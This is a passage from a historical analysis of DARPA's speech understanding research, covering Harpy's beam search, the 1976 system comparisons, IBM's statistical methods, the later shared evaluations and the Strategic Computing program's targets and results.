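| 3 | list these articles | 9 + 2 = 11 | 13 | Dropped: same node, higher total |
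| 3 | list those authors | 7 + 7 = 14 | 13 | Dropped |
| 3 | list these authors | 9 + 7 = 16 | 13 | Dropped |

After the first word, the wrong path is ahead, with a penalty of 3 for "is" against 5 for "list." The beam is wide enough to keep both, so the second word can correct the mistake. In this small grammar, only "there" can follow "is," and it sounds little like "those." With a beam width of 1, the limit at the first step would have been 4, and the program would have dropped "list" with no way to get it back. With an unlimited beam, the program would have kept every path, as Dragon did, and taken far longer on a real network.

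The number of paths Harpy kept varied even though the width was fixed. It kept most of them when many had similar totals, which slowed the search, and dropped nearly all the others when one had a much better total. Harpy typically had to compare only about 3 percent of its network with the sound. Its builders chose the width by trial and error.

Harpy's method had limits that mattered for DARPA's original ambitions, because all knowledge had to fit into a network that grew quickly as the language became richer. Reddy conceded that Harpy was hard to extend to vocabularies of more than 10,000 words, but he didn't consider the problem insurmountable. His group already had a version for the 1,011-word task that kept the network outside main memory and fetched parts of it when needed.

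### The tests of September 1976

Four systems have scores from the end of the program. Wayne Lea and June Shoup compared them in a 1979 review, and Erman and colleagues reproduce the comparison. The fourth system is the one the System Development Corporation built on its own. The system it built with SRI was not tested, and SRI ran its part only with a simulated word recognizer.

| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Branching factor | Semantic error | MIPSS |
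|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Carnegie Mellon) | 184 | 3 men, 2 women | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II (Carnegie Mellon) | 22 | 1 man | 33 | 9% | 85 |
| Hearsay-II, richer grammar | 22 | 1 man | 46 | 26% | 85 |
| HWIM (BBN) | 124 | 3 men | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| System Development | 54 | 1 man | 105 | 76% | 92 |

The branching factor is the average number of words a grammar allows at each point in a sentence. A lower branching factor makes recognition easier, because the program has fewer candidates to tell apart.

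It is unclear whether Hearsay-II also met the error target with the simpler grammar. Its 9 percent error rate was within the target, but that was two mistakes in 22 sentences, a sample small enough to be compatible with a true error rate of almost 30 percent. Reddy gave a semantic error of 16 percent for the same grammar, measured on about 100 sentences, even though those came from the system's training data. Erman and colleagues, who built Hearsay-II, say only that it came close to the targets.

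They also compare Hearsay-II directly with Harpy, since both systems worked on the same task and test data. They credit Harpy's advantage partly to its efficient search, which let it keep doubtful paths for longer, and partly to its better rules for how sounds change between words, which they call an accident of the two systems' histories. Harpy had also been debugged much more, because its structure had settled early and its tests took few resources to run, whereas the builders of Hearsay-II and HWIM made major changes very late in the program. A later deadline might therefore have narrowed the gap, though nobody knows by how much.

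HWIM, short for "Hear What I Mean," had a different task. Wolf describes it in *Voice Technology and BBN* as an assistant for a travel budget manager. Users could ask "What is the round-trip fare to Chicago?" or say "Cancel Jerry's trip to the ASA meeting." Its vocabulary of 1,097 words was about the same size as Harpy's, but BBN gave it a much more general grammar, closer to ordinary English.

Like Hearsay-II, HWIM began by analyzing the sound, proposing words and extending the most promising phrases. To check doubtful words, it generated the sound pattern that each word should produce and compared it with what the speaker had said, an unusual step that required a lot of computation. One of its search strategies guaranteed that the first complete sentence it found would be the best one it could find. Wolf (1977) reported that HWIM interpreted 44 percent of its test sentences correctly in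 October 1976, which matches the 56 percent error in the later comparison.

HWIM missed the 1971 targets for both accuracy and computing time. It needed about 18 times as many instructions as Harpy for each second of speech. But its grammar allowed about six times as many next words on average as Harpy's, and unlike Carnegie Mellon's systems, it had no training sentences from its test speakers. It also made fewer errors than System Development's program, even though that program's grammar allowed fewer next words on average. The four programs therefore can't be ranked by their scores alone.

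The study group had foreseen this problem and asked for good public data on which different groups could run their systems. Without such data, it warned, "it will never be possible to understand the claims or their basis." The contractors still ended up with three different tasks. KubeDojo nevertheless calls the tests an institutional victory, because DARPA could see that one design had met a published target and the others had not. That is true of the two Carnegie Mellon systems, which shared a task, but much less true of the other two, which each had their own.

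### How hard was Harpy's task?

Without a grammar, a program with a 1,011-word vocabulary would have to consider all 1,011 words at every point in a sentence. With a branching factor of 33, it considers about 3 percent of them on average. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Language Modelling* gives results from 1988 for a recognizer with a 997-word vocabulary. The recognizer got 29.4 percent of words wrong without a grammar and 6.3 percent wrong when its designers specified which pairs of words were legal.

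The figure of 33 depends on the counting method. Erman and colleagues report that the grammar allowed an average of 10 next words when averaged over every possible sentence beginning, 17 when averaged over the words in the vocabulary, and 40 in Hearsay-II's test sentences. These methods are all reasonable, but the highest result is four times the lowest.

In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), Frederick Jelinek, who ran a competing speech group at IBM, called the branching factor a "false measure" because it is an ordinary average. Suppose a grammar allows only four-word sentences, with 2 choices for each of the first three words and 100 for the last. The average is (2 + 2 + 2 + 100) / 4 = 26.5, but there are only 2 × 2 × 2 × 100 = 800 possible sentences. A grammar with about 26.5 choices at each of the four words has the same branching factor and allows roughly 493,000 sentences.

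IBM instead used perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power *H*, where *H* is the average uncertainty per word in bits. When all the choices are equally likely, as in the four-word example, perplexity is the number of equal choices per word that would give the same number of sentences. It is about 5.3 (the fourth root of 800) for the first grammar and 26.5 for the second.

Carnegie Mellon's grammar looked more like the first of these. Most words had few possible successors, but words such as "about" or "on" could have up to 300. The university's experiments also support Jelinek's criticism. In a test with 34 sentences, Hearsay-II had a semantic error rate of 11.8 percent with the full vocabulary and the standard grammar, which allowed an average of 36 next words. With only 250 words and a freer grammar, that average was lower, yet the error rate rose to 20.6 percent. Erman and colleagues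 explained that the standard grammar concentrated its choices in a few places, which may have made it the easier language.

Jelinek's numbers are less convincing than his argument. He put the perplexity of the DARPA task at 2, against 7 for IBM's first task, which would make Harpy's achievement look very small. But he identified the DARPA task as "Resource Management," a set of questions about Navy ships, whereas Carnegie Mellon's systems retrieved abstracts. Resource Management is the 997-word task in the 1988 results, and its perplexity was about 60 with a grammar that specified only which words could follow each other. A stricter grammar would lower that number, but Jelinek had evidently confused two programs. He also called Dragon "clearly the best" of the DARPA project's recognizers but gave no scores.

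Training on each speaker made Harpy's task easier too. Reddy's group measured the effect on a much smaller problem, strings of spoken digits. Harpy got 2 percent of the digits wrong when it had templates for the person speaking. With one set of templates for everybody, the error was 7 percent over 20 speakers, 10 of them new to the system. Over the telephone it rose to as much as 11 percent. With a vocabulary of a thousand words instead of ten, differences between speakers would probably have mattered more. In *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon*, Reddy describes Sphinx, which his group demonstrated in 1987, as the first system to recognize a large vocabulary accurately in continuous speech from any speaker.

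Harpy might have missed the 10 percent error target with a modest change of grammar. The comparison of the four systems has no Harpy score for the richer grammar that raised Hearsay-II's semantic error to 26 percent, from 16 percent by Reddy's figures or 9 percent in the comparison. If Harpy's errors had grown in proportion, its 5 percent would have become about 8 percent using Reddy's figures or 14 percent using the comparison's.

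Defenders of the program can reply that the study group had allowed all of this. Five years before the tests, it asked in writing for a highly artificial syntax, a highly constrained task and some tuning for each speaker. Carnegie Mellon didn't loosen the targets after seeing its results. The targets weren't obviously easy either, since the group itself gave the project only a "moderate chance of success" and none of the other systems clearly met them. Wolf adds that the goal was always to develop the technology, not to apply it immediately.

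SUR met its 1971 targets, with some doubt about the number of speakers and the amount of tuning. Meeting them doesn't establish how large the achievement was, because the study group set a number for the vocabulary but none for the grammar. IBM's researchers wrote in 1983 that vocabulary size alone was "practically useless as a measure of difficulty." A contractor could choose a tightly restricted language or something closer to ordinary English, and the harder choice earned no credit. Carnegie Mellon chose the tighter language for Harpy, as the targets allowed, and passed, while BBN chose the looser one for HWIM and failed. The 1976 tests did not include Harpy on BBN's grammar or HWIM on Carnegie Mellon's, so they can't show how much of the difference came from the programs and how much from the tasks.

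## From the 1976 demonstration to speech recognition in use

After the tests of September 1976, DARPA stopped funding speech understanding research, and it did not return to the field on a large scale until 1984. Dictation programs that let ordinary computer users speak without pausing between words went on sale in 1997, 21 years after Harpy's demonstration.

### Why DARPA paid for no second phase

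Roland and Shiman's explanation, that the research missed its benchmarks, fits poorly with Harpy's results and with the order of events. On 13 November 1975, ten months before the tests, IPTO brought its speech contractors together with other government offices that might use their work. According to Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975), Major Carlstrom of IPTO said that researchers could now demonstrate things that had not been realistic before, but that funding had reached "a very strained point." The DARPA program would end in another year, and he thought it would probably be hard to maintain the level of spending. He was worried about what would happen then and about how much other agencies planned to spend.

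DARPA thus already expected to spend less on speech before it had any final scores. The argument over the tests may have helped turn a reduction into a complete stop, but money was short by then.

There was no obvious customer either. At the workshop, Woods of BBN made a general case for speech, citing experiments in which people solved problems together faster in every arrangement that let them talk than in any that did not. But some of the offices represented there were working on simpler technology. The Army's tactical data systems project presented a word recognition system, and a Federal Aviation Administration researcher spoke about isolated words and small vocabularies. Recognizing isolated words is simpler because the system does not have to find where one word ends and the next begins, one of the hardest parts of recognizing connected speech.

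Military interest in speech continued. Two Navy centers and NASA later sponsored a symposium. Its co-chairman, Curran, traced the symposium partly to the 1975 workshop in *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Applications*. This interest produced no sponsor for the second five years that Roberts had planned.

In April 1975 Licklider, then running IPTO for the second time, warned contractors that Heilmeier, the agency's new director, was criticizing the speech program because it was not tied to a project that the military services would take over. Licklider added that Heilmeier had at first been very cool toward speech understanding but had just put it on his list of important things IPTO could do, provided the military had a clear use for it. The list also included getting computers to pick out key words in a stream of speech.

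Heilmeier explained his thinking in an interview, DARPA's *Dr. George Heilmeier* (2007). He thought that some of the AI research he inherited was fine work but that it wasn't contributing to national security. He offered to keep funding basic research if the researchers also worked on near-term problems that DARPA considered important. His examples were recognizing a Morse code operator by his touch on the key and detecting submarines in recordings of underwater sound. He wanted to know what the technology could do "now, not 20 years from now." Speech understanding was a poor candidate by that standard, and he was right about the timing, since general-purpose products took 21 years.

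He also told DARPA's interviewer, with regret, that he might have given computer science too little time because he had concentrated so hard on a few projects, including stealth aircraft. He said stealth rested on a principle that engineers could already apply, while computing still needed inventions and had "a longer cycle time." Although he was a director known for milestones, his explanation is close to the view that the pace of research depends on the science.

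AI researchers remembered him less kindly. Newell told the historian Arthur Norberg in *An Interview with Allen Newell* (1991) that Heilmeier announced when he arrived that DARPA would leave university research to the National Science Foundation, though Newell didn't think he had ever seen this in writing. He also recalled a meeting at which Heilmeier lectured IPTO's researchers for several hours and nobody answered back. Norberg had noticed that Heilmeier never discussed information processing with Congress, and when he asked why, Heilmeier said Congress would have cut it.

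Licklider, who had argued for the speech program inside DARPA, later conceded part of Heilmeier's case. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) quotes him as recalling a widespread feeling that "it wasn't really time yet to drive for a workable system." The computer scientist Mark Stefik reported in 1985 that some observers saw SUR as a warning against imposing short-term milestones on an undeveloped field.

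The most likely explanation is that money was tight, the director wanted a military buyer, and the best system took minutes and several dollars to process a sentence. Meeting the 1971 targets could not solve those problems, because the targets were for a research prototype and did not include demand for it.

### Did DARPA cancel a Carnegie Mellon contract in 1974?

According to a popular story, DARPA had expected a system that would obey a pilot's spoken commands. It felt misled when Carnegie Mellon produced one that understood words only in a particular order, and in 1974 it cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year.

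The date is wrong for Speech Understanding Research (SUR). Reddy presented Carnegie Mellon's speech research as a DARPA contractor at the November 1975 workshop, and his group demonstrated Harpy and Hearsay-II in September 1976. Heilmeier, who is usually blamed, became DARPA's director only in late 1974, by his own account.

The sum is also suspect because $3 million a year was Roberts's commitment to the whole program. Newell told Norberg that Roberts once capped Carnegie Mellon's DARPA funding at "1.5," evidently meaning $1.5 million a year, and Norberg dated the cap to about 1972. If the cap covered speech research, the supposed contract would have been twice the university's total DARPA funding.

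The written targets do not mention pilots either. They allowed a highly artificial grammar and assumed a quiet room, whereas cockpits are noisy. A DARPA official might still have hoped for more, but Carnegie Mellon had not promised more in the targets.

The story has some basis, since some DARPA managers thought SUR had failed and the agency refused to renew it. AI researchers were also under pressure in the mid-1970s to justify their budgets. Whoever first told the story may have merged these events and attributed the whole program's annual budget to one university. However, the sources indicate that SUR ran its full five years, and they don't support a cancellation in 1974.

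DARPA also kept funding Carnegie Mellon. Norberg had seen a summary of the computer science department's funding for 1977 to 1979, in which about $6 million of more than $8 million came from IPTO. Newell was sure that none of it was for speech.

### IBM's statistical approach

The contractors fared differently when the funding ended. According to Newell, BBN had no other money for its speech project, so the project stopped. At Carnegie Mellon, Reddy collected small grants from other sources, moved some of the work to minicomputers and continued at a reduced rate. Newell attributed this to a department in which people and money could move between projects. That flexibility preserved a team that DARPA's tightly managed program had built up and then stopped funding.

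IBM never stopped. Its group under Jelinek treated speech recognition as a problem in statistics. Let *A* stand for the recorded sound and *W* for a possible string of words. The recognizer looks for the *W* that is most probable given *A*, which by Bayes's rule is the one with the largest value of

P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*)

The first term, the acoustic model, is the probability that a person saying those words would produce that sound. The second, the language model, is the probability that anyone would say those words at all. The computer estimates both from examples.

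IBM's group built its language models from N-grams, which are runs of *N* words. Suppose *N* is 3 and a collection of text contains "list those" 50 times, followed by "articles" 10 times and by "particles" once. The model gives "articles" a probability of 10/50, or 0.20, and "particles" 1/50, or 0.02. If the sound fits "particles" three times as well as "articles," the recognizer scores "articles" at 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 and "particles" at 0.02 × 3 = 0.06, so it still chooses "articles."

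A recognizer that uses an N-gram model doesn't need a hand-written grammar. The model can be made to give some probability to any sequence of words in its vocabulary, whereas Harpy could recognize only the sentences its builders had allowed. But such a recognizer needs a great deal of text, recorded speech and computing power. James Baker, who had built Dragon at Carnegie Mellon, joined IBM in 1975 with his wife, Janet Baker, another speech researcher. Their program at IBM had a 1,000-word vocabulary and took roughly an hour to decode one sentence on a mainframe.

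The Bakers wanted IBM to sell simpler systems sooner. They left in 1979 for a subsidiary of Exxon, which abandoned speech recognition less than three years later. In 1982 they founded Dragon Systems. IBM's researchers kept refining their method. KubeDojo's timeline lists their 1983 paper on a "maximum likelihood approach" and a 1985 remark by IBM's Robert Mercer that "There is no data like more data."

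### DARPA's return and the shared tests

DARPA resumed large-scale speech research in 1984 as part of Strategic Computing. Carnegie Mellon, BBN, SRI and MIT took part again, and IBM and Dragon Systems joined them.

This time DARPA and the researchers agreed beforehand on how to run the tests, which the National Research Council attributes directly to the controversy over SUR. Newell's study group had asked for common data in 1971, so DARPA took more than a decade to follow its own advisers' recommendation. Charles Wayne, a DARPA program manager, became most closely associated with the new testing system. KubeDojo credits him with restarting the funding in the mid-1980s, but by another account he came to DARPA only in 1988, four years after funding resumed.

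Each year, DARPA set a task, and the groups received the same recordings to train their programs. The National Bureau of Standards, later renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, helped run the evaluations on common test material. The researchers then met to compare results and explain their methods. DARPA also helped found the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, which gave outsiders access to the same data.

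The main score was the word error rate:

(words substituted + words missed + words added) / words actually spoken

If somebody says "list those articles" and the program recognizes "list these articles," the word error rate is 33 percent. SUR measured semantic error, which might not count such a mistake, so Harpy's 5 percent is not comparable with the word error rates of later systems.

Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx in 1987, and by 1989 it recognized about 94 percent of words correctly on a thousand-word task, without the training on each speaker that Harpy had needed. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) credits a later version, Sphinx-II, with the highest accuracy in DARPA's 1992 evaluation. The tests became harder, moving from 1,000-word vocabularies read aloud to 5,000 and then 20,000 words, and later to broadcasts and telephone conversations.

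In 1988 DARPA started a second program, whose common task was booking a flight by voice. The initial database covered ten American cities. Language Industry Monitor's *ARPA's Deep Pockets* (1993) reports that several laboratories had well-functioning prototypes by 1993. But Madeleine Bates of BBN warned that much of the work behind them was hand-tooling that could not be transferred to a new application.

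The shared tests may be the best evidence for active management in the speech work. IBM and AT&T's Bell Laboratories took part voluntarily because their managers found the evaluations useful. The National Research Council found that every participant quickly adopted the most successful techniques, which then moved into products. Yet DARPA managed this program differently from SUR. It measured progress every year, and a group that did badly could copy the groups that did best and try again. SUR tested its contractors once, at the end, and let each choose its own task.

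Critics mainly complained that a year was too short. One participant in a 1992 workshop said that frequent evaluations might encourage researchers "to hug the shore" instead of trying risky, long-term work. Remko Scha, a former BBN researcher quoted by Language Industry Monitor, praised DARPA for making people focus on specific problems and test their claims, but suggested it might now leave them alone for five years or so.

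### How long the road to use was

In 1976 Reddy predicted that engineers could build a $20,000 system that recognized connected speech within ten years. He and his coauthors later admitted that the work took longer, though the eventual products cost far less.

| Event | Year | Years after the 1976 demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's group publishes its maximum likelihood paper | 1983 | 7 |
| DARPA resumes large-scale speech funding | 1984 | 8 |
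| Carnegie Mellon demonstrates Sphinx | 1987 | 11 |
| Annual shared tests are under way | 1988 | 12 |
| Dragon Systems introduces DragonDictate, which requires pauses between words | 1990 | 14 |
| Dragon NaturallySpeaking and IBM's ViaVoice accept connected speech | 1997 | 21 |

DragonDictate was the first large-vocabulary product for general dictation, according to the National Research Council. People with disabilities used it, but the need to pause between words limited its wider appeal. Because SUR was about connected speech, the fairer measure of its lag is the 21 years between the 1976 demonstration and NaturallySpeaking, which appeared in July 1997 with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. ViaVoice followed in August, and together the two products sold more than 75,000 copies by the end of the year.

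Dictation falls slightly short of SUR's goal of speech understanding, because the program only has to transcribe the words. The brokerage Charles Schwab came closer with a telephone service, built on DARPA-funded technology, that interpreted requests for stock quotes and recognized the names of 13,000 securities. The service was operating by 1999, so the lag between the 1976 demonstration and this kind of use was at most 23 years.

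Connected-speech dictation reached the public 26 years after SUR began in 1971. DARPA's deadline covered the first five of those years, or about a fifth. Even if the deadline had halved the time needed to build Harpy, it would have saved five years, and users would have benefited only if nothing else was holding the technology back.

Slow computers were holding speech recognition back. In 1976 Harpy ran 80 times too slowly to keep up with a speaker. Huang and colleagues describe computing power for a given cost as doubling every 12 to 18 months. An 80-fold gain takes 6.3 doublings, so a machine of the same price could have kept up by some time between about 1983 and 1986. The Bakers' program at IBM took an hour per sentence, which is about 1,200 times too slow for a three-second sentence. Closing that gap would take a little over ten doublings, or 10 to 15 years from the late 1970s. These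 rough estimates assume a large shared computer, and a desktop machine would have taken longer to catch up.

Dragon Systems aimed from the beginning for the best recognition that could run in real time on the desktop computers of the day. The Bakers set up the team to build a connected-speech product only after realizing in late 1993 that desktop computers would soon be fast enough. They launched the product, NaturallySpeaking, less than four years later. Huang and colleagues credit the company's success more to simplified methods that performed well for the computing they used than to radically new ones.

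### Whether SUR shortened the road

The case that the 1976 demonstration led to speech recognition in use starts with two techniques. Dragon was one of the first programs to treat speech as a hidden Markov process, in which the recognizer receives only the sound and has to infer the sequence of states that produced it. Harpy introduced beam search, which Huang and colleagues call the most widely used efficient search method for decades afterward. Sphinx combined statistical models of this kind with a single overall search, much as Dragon and Harpy had done. Baker and Reddy, Huang's coauthors, are describing their own work, but the line of descent from Dragon and Harpy to Sphinx is clear enough.

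SUR also trained people. Baker went from the program to IBM and then to the company that sold the first big dictation product. By 1993, IBM, Apple and Microsoft had all hired speech researchers from Carnegie Mellon. Newell thought the competition had helped, though he had chaired the group that wrote the targets and so was defending his own design. Some contractors complained that they would have done better if DARPA had let them go their own way, but Newell told Norberg that facing a runoff after five years was "forced science" and that it "really pays off."

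Much of SUR's effort went into linguistic knowledge that researchers wrote by hand. The 1971 study group had recommended using six levels of knowledge, from raw acoustics up to meaning, and early experiments that Woods described at the 1975 workshop seemed to support this recommendation. People tried to identify speech sounds from spectrograms, which show a sound's frequencies over time, while seeing only a small part at a time. They got about 25 percent wrong, even though they were allowed to give several possible answers. When they could search the vocabulary by computer and use their sense of what the sentence might mean, they identified 96 percent of the words.

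Programs clearly needed context, but N-gram counts could supply much of it. It was a mistake to assume that context had to take the form of rules about grammar and meaning. Hearsay-II and HWIM both depended on elaborate hand-built knowledge, and the field later moved away from their approach. Language Industry Monitor judged that SUR had produced no "meaningful technical advancement" and cited an industry analyst's observation that SUR's most successful system had virtually no linguistic abilities. That judgment is too harsh, given the later use of beam search. In 1999 the National Research Council noted that some researchers had begun adding grammar and meaning back to statistical systems to improve them.

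Dragon's success is weak evidence for mission-oriented management, because neither SUR's targets nor its program manager pointed the Bakers toward Markov models. The underlying mathematics came from L. E. Baum and J. A. Eagon at the Institute for Defense Analyses, who published it in 1967. The Bakers became interested in speech at Rockefeller University in 1970 and moved to Carnegie Mellon because Rockefeller lacked speech experts and suitable computers. Their statistical approach was well outside the mainstream of AI at Carnegie Mellon, but SUR gave them valuable colleagues and machines.

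IBM is a natural comparison because it had a large group working on the same problem without DARPA's deadline. Its example shows that serious work on connected speech could continue without SUR, but not how fast that work would have gone if SUR had never existed, since IBM had employed the Bakers for four years and later took part in DARPA's evaluations. ViaVoice came out a month after NaturallySpeaking, which suggests that both companies had been waiting for the same computers. But IBM finished ViaVoice in a crash program after Dragon's launch, so competition also affected the release date.

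SUR probably led to some laboratory results sooner, mostly through Harpy's search method and the people the program trained. It probably had much less effect on when usable products appeared, because those required cheap, fast computers, whoever did the research.

IBM's internal records from before the Bakers arrived in 1975 could test this by showing whether Jelinek's group already had working Markov models and an efficient search. If it did, SUR contributed little to the statistical approach. The stack decoder may also have been a substitute for beam search, since Huang and colleagues list it among the methods that proved themselves in practice. It would help to know who developed it and when it became good enough to replace Harpy's beam search.

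Another comparison is with the European groups that later joined the shared tests, such as Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI. If they reached Sphinx's level at about the same time, using little that came from SUR's contractors, the program can't have saved much time. BBN, which stopped speech research after 1976, could also be compared with Carnegie Mellon, which continued. If BBN caught up within a year or two of its return, the skills developed under SUR and maintained at Carnegie Mellon were easy to replace. This comparison would have to use results from the first years after 1984, before the shared tests had spread the best methods.

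## Which Strategic Computing targets were met

Strategic Computing met most of its dated targets for speech and language but missed those for vision and expert systems. Only one of its three original applications, the battle management system, reached military users, and then only in part. The Navy was using one piece of it by 1987. DARPA had cancelled the Army's land vehicle by the summer of 1988, and the Pilot's Associate ended around 1991 without going into service.

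### The plan of October 1983

DARPA drew the program as a pyramid. The bottom layer was infrastructure, shared resources such as networks, research computers and a service that made chips to researchers' designs. Above it were chips, then computers, and then the "intelligent functions" of vision, speech, expert systems and natural language (the ability to work with ordinary English). The three military applications rested on these layers. At the top was the overall goal, a broad base of machine intelligence technology.

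The program's upper layers were supposed to set the requirements for the lower layers that supported them. In DARPA's 1983 plan, for example, the land vehicle had to see well enough to travel at up to 60 kilometers an hour. An experimental university robot needed 15 minutes of computing for every meter it moved down a corridor, so seeing at walking pace would take about 1,000 times as much computing power. The planners estimated that the vehicle's long-range goals would require a trillion operations a second, though elsewhere in the plan they put its needs at 10 to 100 billion. Only computers with many processors working in parallel could reach such speeds, and fitting them into a vehicle would take smaller, denser chips.

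The vehicle was meant to advance mainly vision research, the cockpit assistant speech research, and the naval system natural-language research. All three needed expert systems.

DARPA set dates for the layers in a time line, with a chart for each field and application covering fiscal years 1984 to 1993. (The federal fiscal year ends on 30 September.) Vision researchers, for example, were to model simple terrain with crude objects by 1986, match landmarks to a map by 1988, handle complex terrain by 1990, and carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings by 1992. The vehicle's designers could use the charts to see which capabilities to expect in a given year.

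The planners hedged these dates. They wrote that the charts were open to new opportunities and that the applications might change, for instance from a land vehicle to an undersea one. They also wrote, "we believe that the goals are achievable."

The best-known speech targets come from a draft, not the final plan. The Good Science Project says the SC plan promised a 10,000-word vocabulary in an office and 500 words in a noisy place. Roland and Shiman trace that pair to Kahn's draft of May 1983, which gave no dates for it. By October, DARPA had four dated speech targets. It had kept the 10,000-word goal, due in 1992, but reduced the goal for noisy places to 200 words, due in 1989.

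### The targets and the results

The table applies the three tests of "on schedule" to the main targets, with 1993 as the deadline for the system and use tests. Target dates are fiscal years.

| Area | Target | Result | Targets test | System test | Use test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 1 billion signal-processing operations a second by 1986 | A general parallel machine sustained 2 to 10 billion by 1988 | Unclear | Yes | Yes, in research |
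| Computers | 1 trillion operations a second within a decade | Not reached by 1993 | No | No | No |
| Computers | 1,000 processors in one machine | About 65,000 simple processors in 1987 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in research |
| Speech in noise | 100 words from a known speaker by 1986; 200 words from any speaker by 1989 | 200-word system on trial in fighters by 1987 | Probably | Yes | Trials only |
| Speech in quiet | 1,000 words, adapting to the speaker, by 1988 | 1,000 words from any speaker in 1987 | Yes, except perhaps for speed | Yes | No |
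| Speech in moderate noise | 10,000 words from any speaker by 1992 | Running by the end of SC | Yes, perhaps some months late | Yes | No |
| Language | Answer queries and commands by 1986 | Answered naval staff's queries in August 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a Navy test bed |
| Language | Understand paragraphs on one subject by 1988 | Processed reports of equipment failures in 1986 | Yes, on a narrow subject | Yes | No |
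| Language | Hold a planning conversation by 1990; support several users by 1993 | Handled vague queries in 1987 | Unclear | In part | Unclear |
| Vision | Reconnaissance in changing surroundings by 1992 | DARPA dropped the target in 1987 | No | No | No |
| Expert systems | 30,000 rules, running 12,000 a second, by 1993 | No general-purpose system of this size | No | No | Custom-built systems only |
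| Land vehicle | 50 km cross-country, at up to 60 km/h | Passed obstacle tests in 1987; cancelled by 1988 | No | No | No |
| Pilot's Associate | Assist a combat pilot in real time | Demonstrations in 1988 and 1989; ended about 1991 | No | No | No |
| Battle Management | Assess threats, propose and simulate actions, and write plans | Fleet readiness system in use by 1987 | In part | In part | Yes, for that part |

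The computer results came from the Connection Machine 2. DARPA placed at least sixteen of them with various organizations. The table leaves out gallium arsenide chips, because DARPA moved that work to the missile defense program in 1984. It also leaves out four applications that DARPA added by 1987, including a battle planning system for the Army and "smart" weapons. Roland and Shiman think the results of these later applications came closer to what was promised, because their planners knew more about what the technology could do. The added applications also took money from the original three.

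### Speech and language

Roland and Shiman conclude that speech recognition exceeded the plan's numerical targets. In January 1986, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated a system that recognized 250 words of connected speech from any speaker. By 1987, in the work that produced Sphinx, its system recognized 1,000 words with 95 percent accuracy, ahead of the 1988 target date. The task was also harder than the one in the plan, which allowed the system to adapt to each speaker.

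The doubt is whether Carnegie Mellon's system was fast enough. DARPA wanted speech input in real time, with the computer keeping up with the speaker. The Good Science Project reports that the system did this, but Roland and Shiman put it at "10 times real time," which in speech research normally means that the computer takes ten seconds to process one second of speech.

For speech recognition in noise, Texas Instruments had a 200-word connected-speech system aboard F-16 fighters for pilots to test by 1987. If it worked for any pilot without being trained on that pilot's voice, it met the 1989 target two years early.

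Roland and Shiman report that the 10,000-word systems were running by the end of SC and that contractors were fitting them into military applications. SC ended in June 1993, nine months after the target date, so the systems may have been slightly late. They were not yet in routine use. As with Harpy in 1976, a laboratory system met its written goal well before people could buy one like it.

The record on language is also good, but the evidence is thinner. BBN's IRUS system, which had a vocabulary of about 5,000 words, answered questions that naval staff asked in their own terms. DARPA and the Navy saw it work in August 1986, shortly before the first deadline. IRUS was part of the language program, and its job was to work out what a query meant, whether spoken or typed. Recognizing spoken words was a separate problem. The Good Science Project nevertheless counts the 5,000 words as a speech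 vocabulary, which would make IRUS one of the most advanced speech recognizers of its day.

New York University and the System Development Corporation built a program called PROTEUS to understand written text. In 1986 it successfully processed Navy reports of equipment failures, two years before the target date for understanding paragraphs on a single subject. The planners had suggested intelligence reports about air threats as an example. PROTEUS's first reports were about broken air compressors, a much narrower subject that didn't involve an enemy concealing information.

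BBN then developed IRUS into JANUS, which was designed to handle vague or confusing queries and worked in a demonstration for the Army in the fall of 1987. Answering vague queries still fell short of the planning conversation due in 1990 and of the system due in 1993, which was supposed to help several users plan while also understanding streams of incoming text.

Roland and Shiman nevertheless judge that language research exceeded its milestones, with lower error rates and larger vocabularies than DARPA had planned. They add that developers had to custom-build the parts that explained a system's reasoning or acquired new knowledge. This fell short of DARPA's goal of general-purpose language software that it could put into many applications.

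### Vision and expert systems

Roland and Shiman judged that vision fell furthest short of its goals. By 1987 DARPA had withdrawn three of its most ambitious vision targets: reconnaissance in changing surroundings, three-dimensional vision at a trillion instructions a second, and vision programs running on a million processors. More computing power helped vision less than it helped the other AI fields. Computers could take in images but lacked methods for interpreting them as quickly and accurately as humans do.

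That weakened the reasoning behind the plan. In 1983 the planners had written that vision for navigation was "severely constrained by lack of adequate computing hardware." They also said that researchers needed better ways to recognize objects in shadow, from different angles or partly hidden, but they expected to solve both problems within the program. Their theory about hardware was never fully tested, though. The Connection Machine 2's best sustained speed in 1988 was a hundredth of the trillion operations a second they thought the vehicle would eventually need.

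The plan was more precise for expert systems. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and could apply 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA wanted systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 a second, which meant 15 times as many rules at 120 to 240 times the speed. The planners warned that these speeds were only for comparison, because later rules would be more complicated and take more computing to apply.

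DARPA hired two young companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build general-purpose tools that others could use to make expert systems for particular jobs. In a 1987 encyclopedia article, Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led the work at Teknowledge, described SC's goal as 10,000 rules or more. When he revised the article for the 1992 edition, he gave no forecast of speed. Neither company delivered the general tool DARPA wanted, and DARPA stopped paying for the work after fiscal 1990. Their software did help some application builders, who otherwise wrote expert systems for one job at a time.

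In its plan for a second phase, to run from 1990 to 1995, DARPA changed the pyramid by merging the machine intelligence layer into a broader one called software.

### The Pilot's Associate

DARPA's 1983 plan described combat pilots as overwhelmed by data and by the dozens of switches, buttons and knobs on their controls. The Pilot's Associate was to take over routine chores, detect failures early and help with tactics. A pilot would train it to his own preferences, for example by telling it to reset the aircraft's controls in a certain way if a wing was damaged. Associates in different aircraft would automatically share some of what they had learned.

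All of the equipment would have to fit in a cockpit. The speech system would have to work in noise of up to 115 decibels, through a helmet and face mask, while the pilot was under stress and experiencing several times the normal force of gravity. Monitoring the basic flight systems alone might take several thousand rules, which the computer would have to process perhaps 100 times faster than existing technology allowed.

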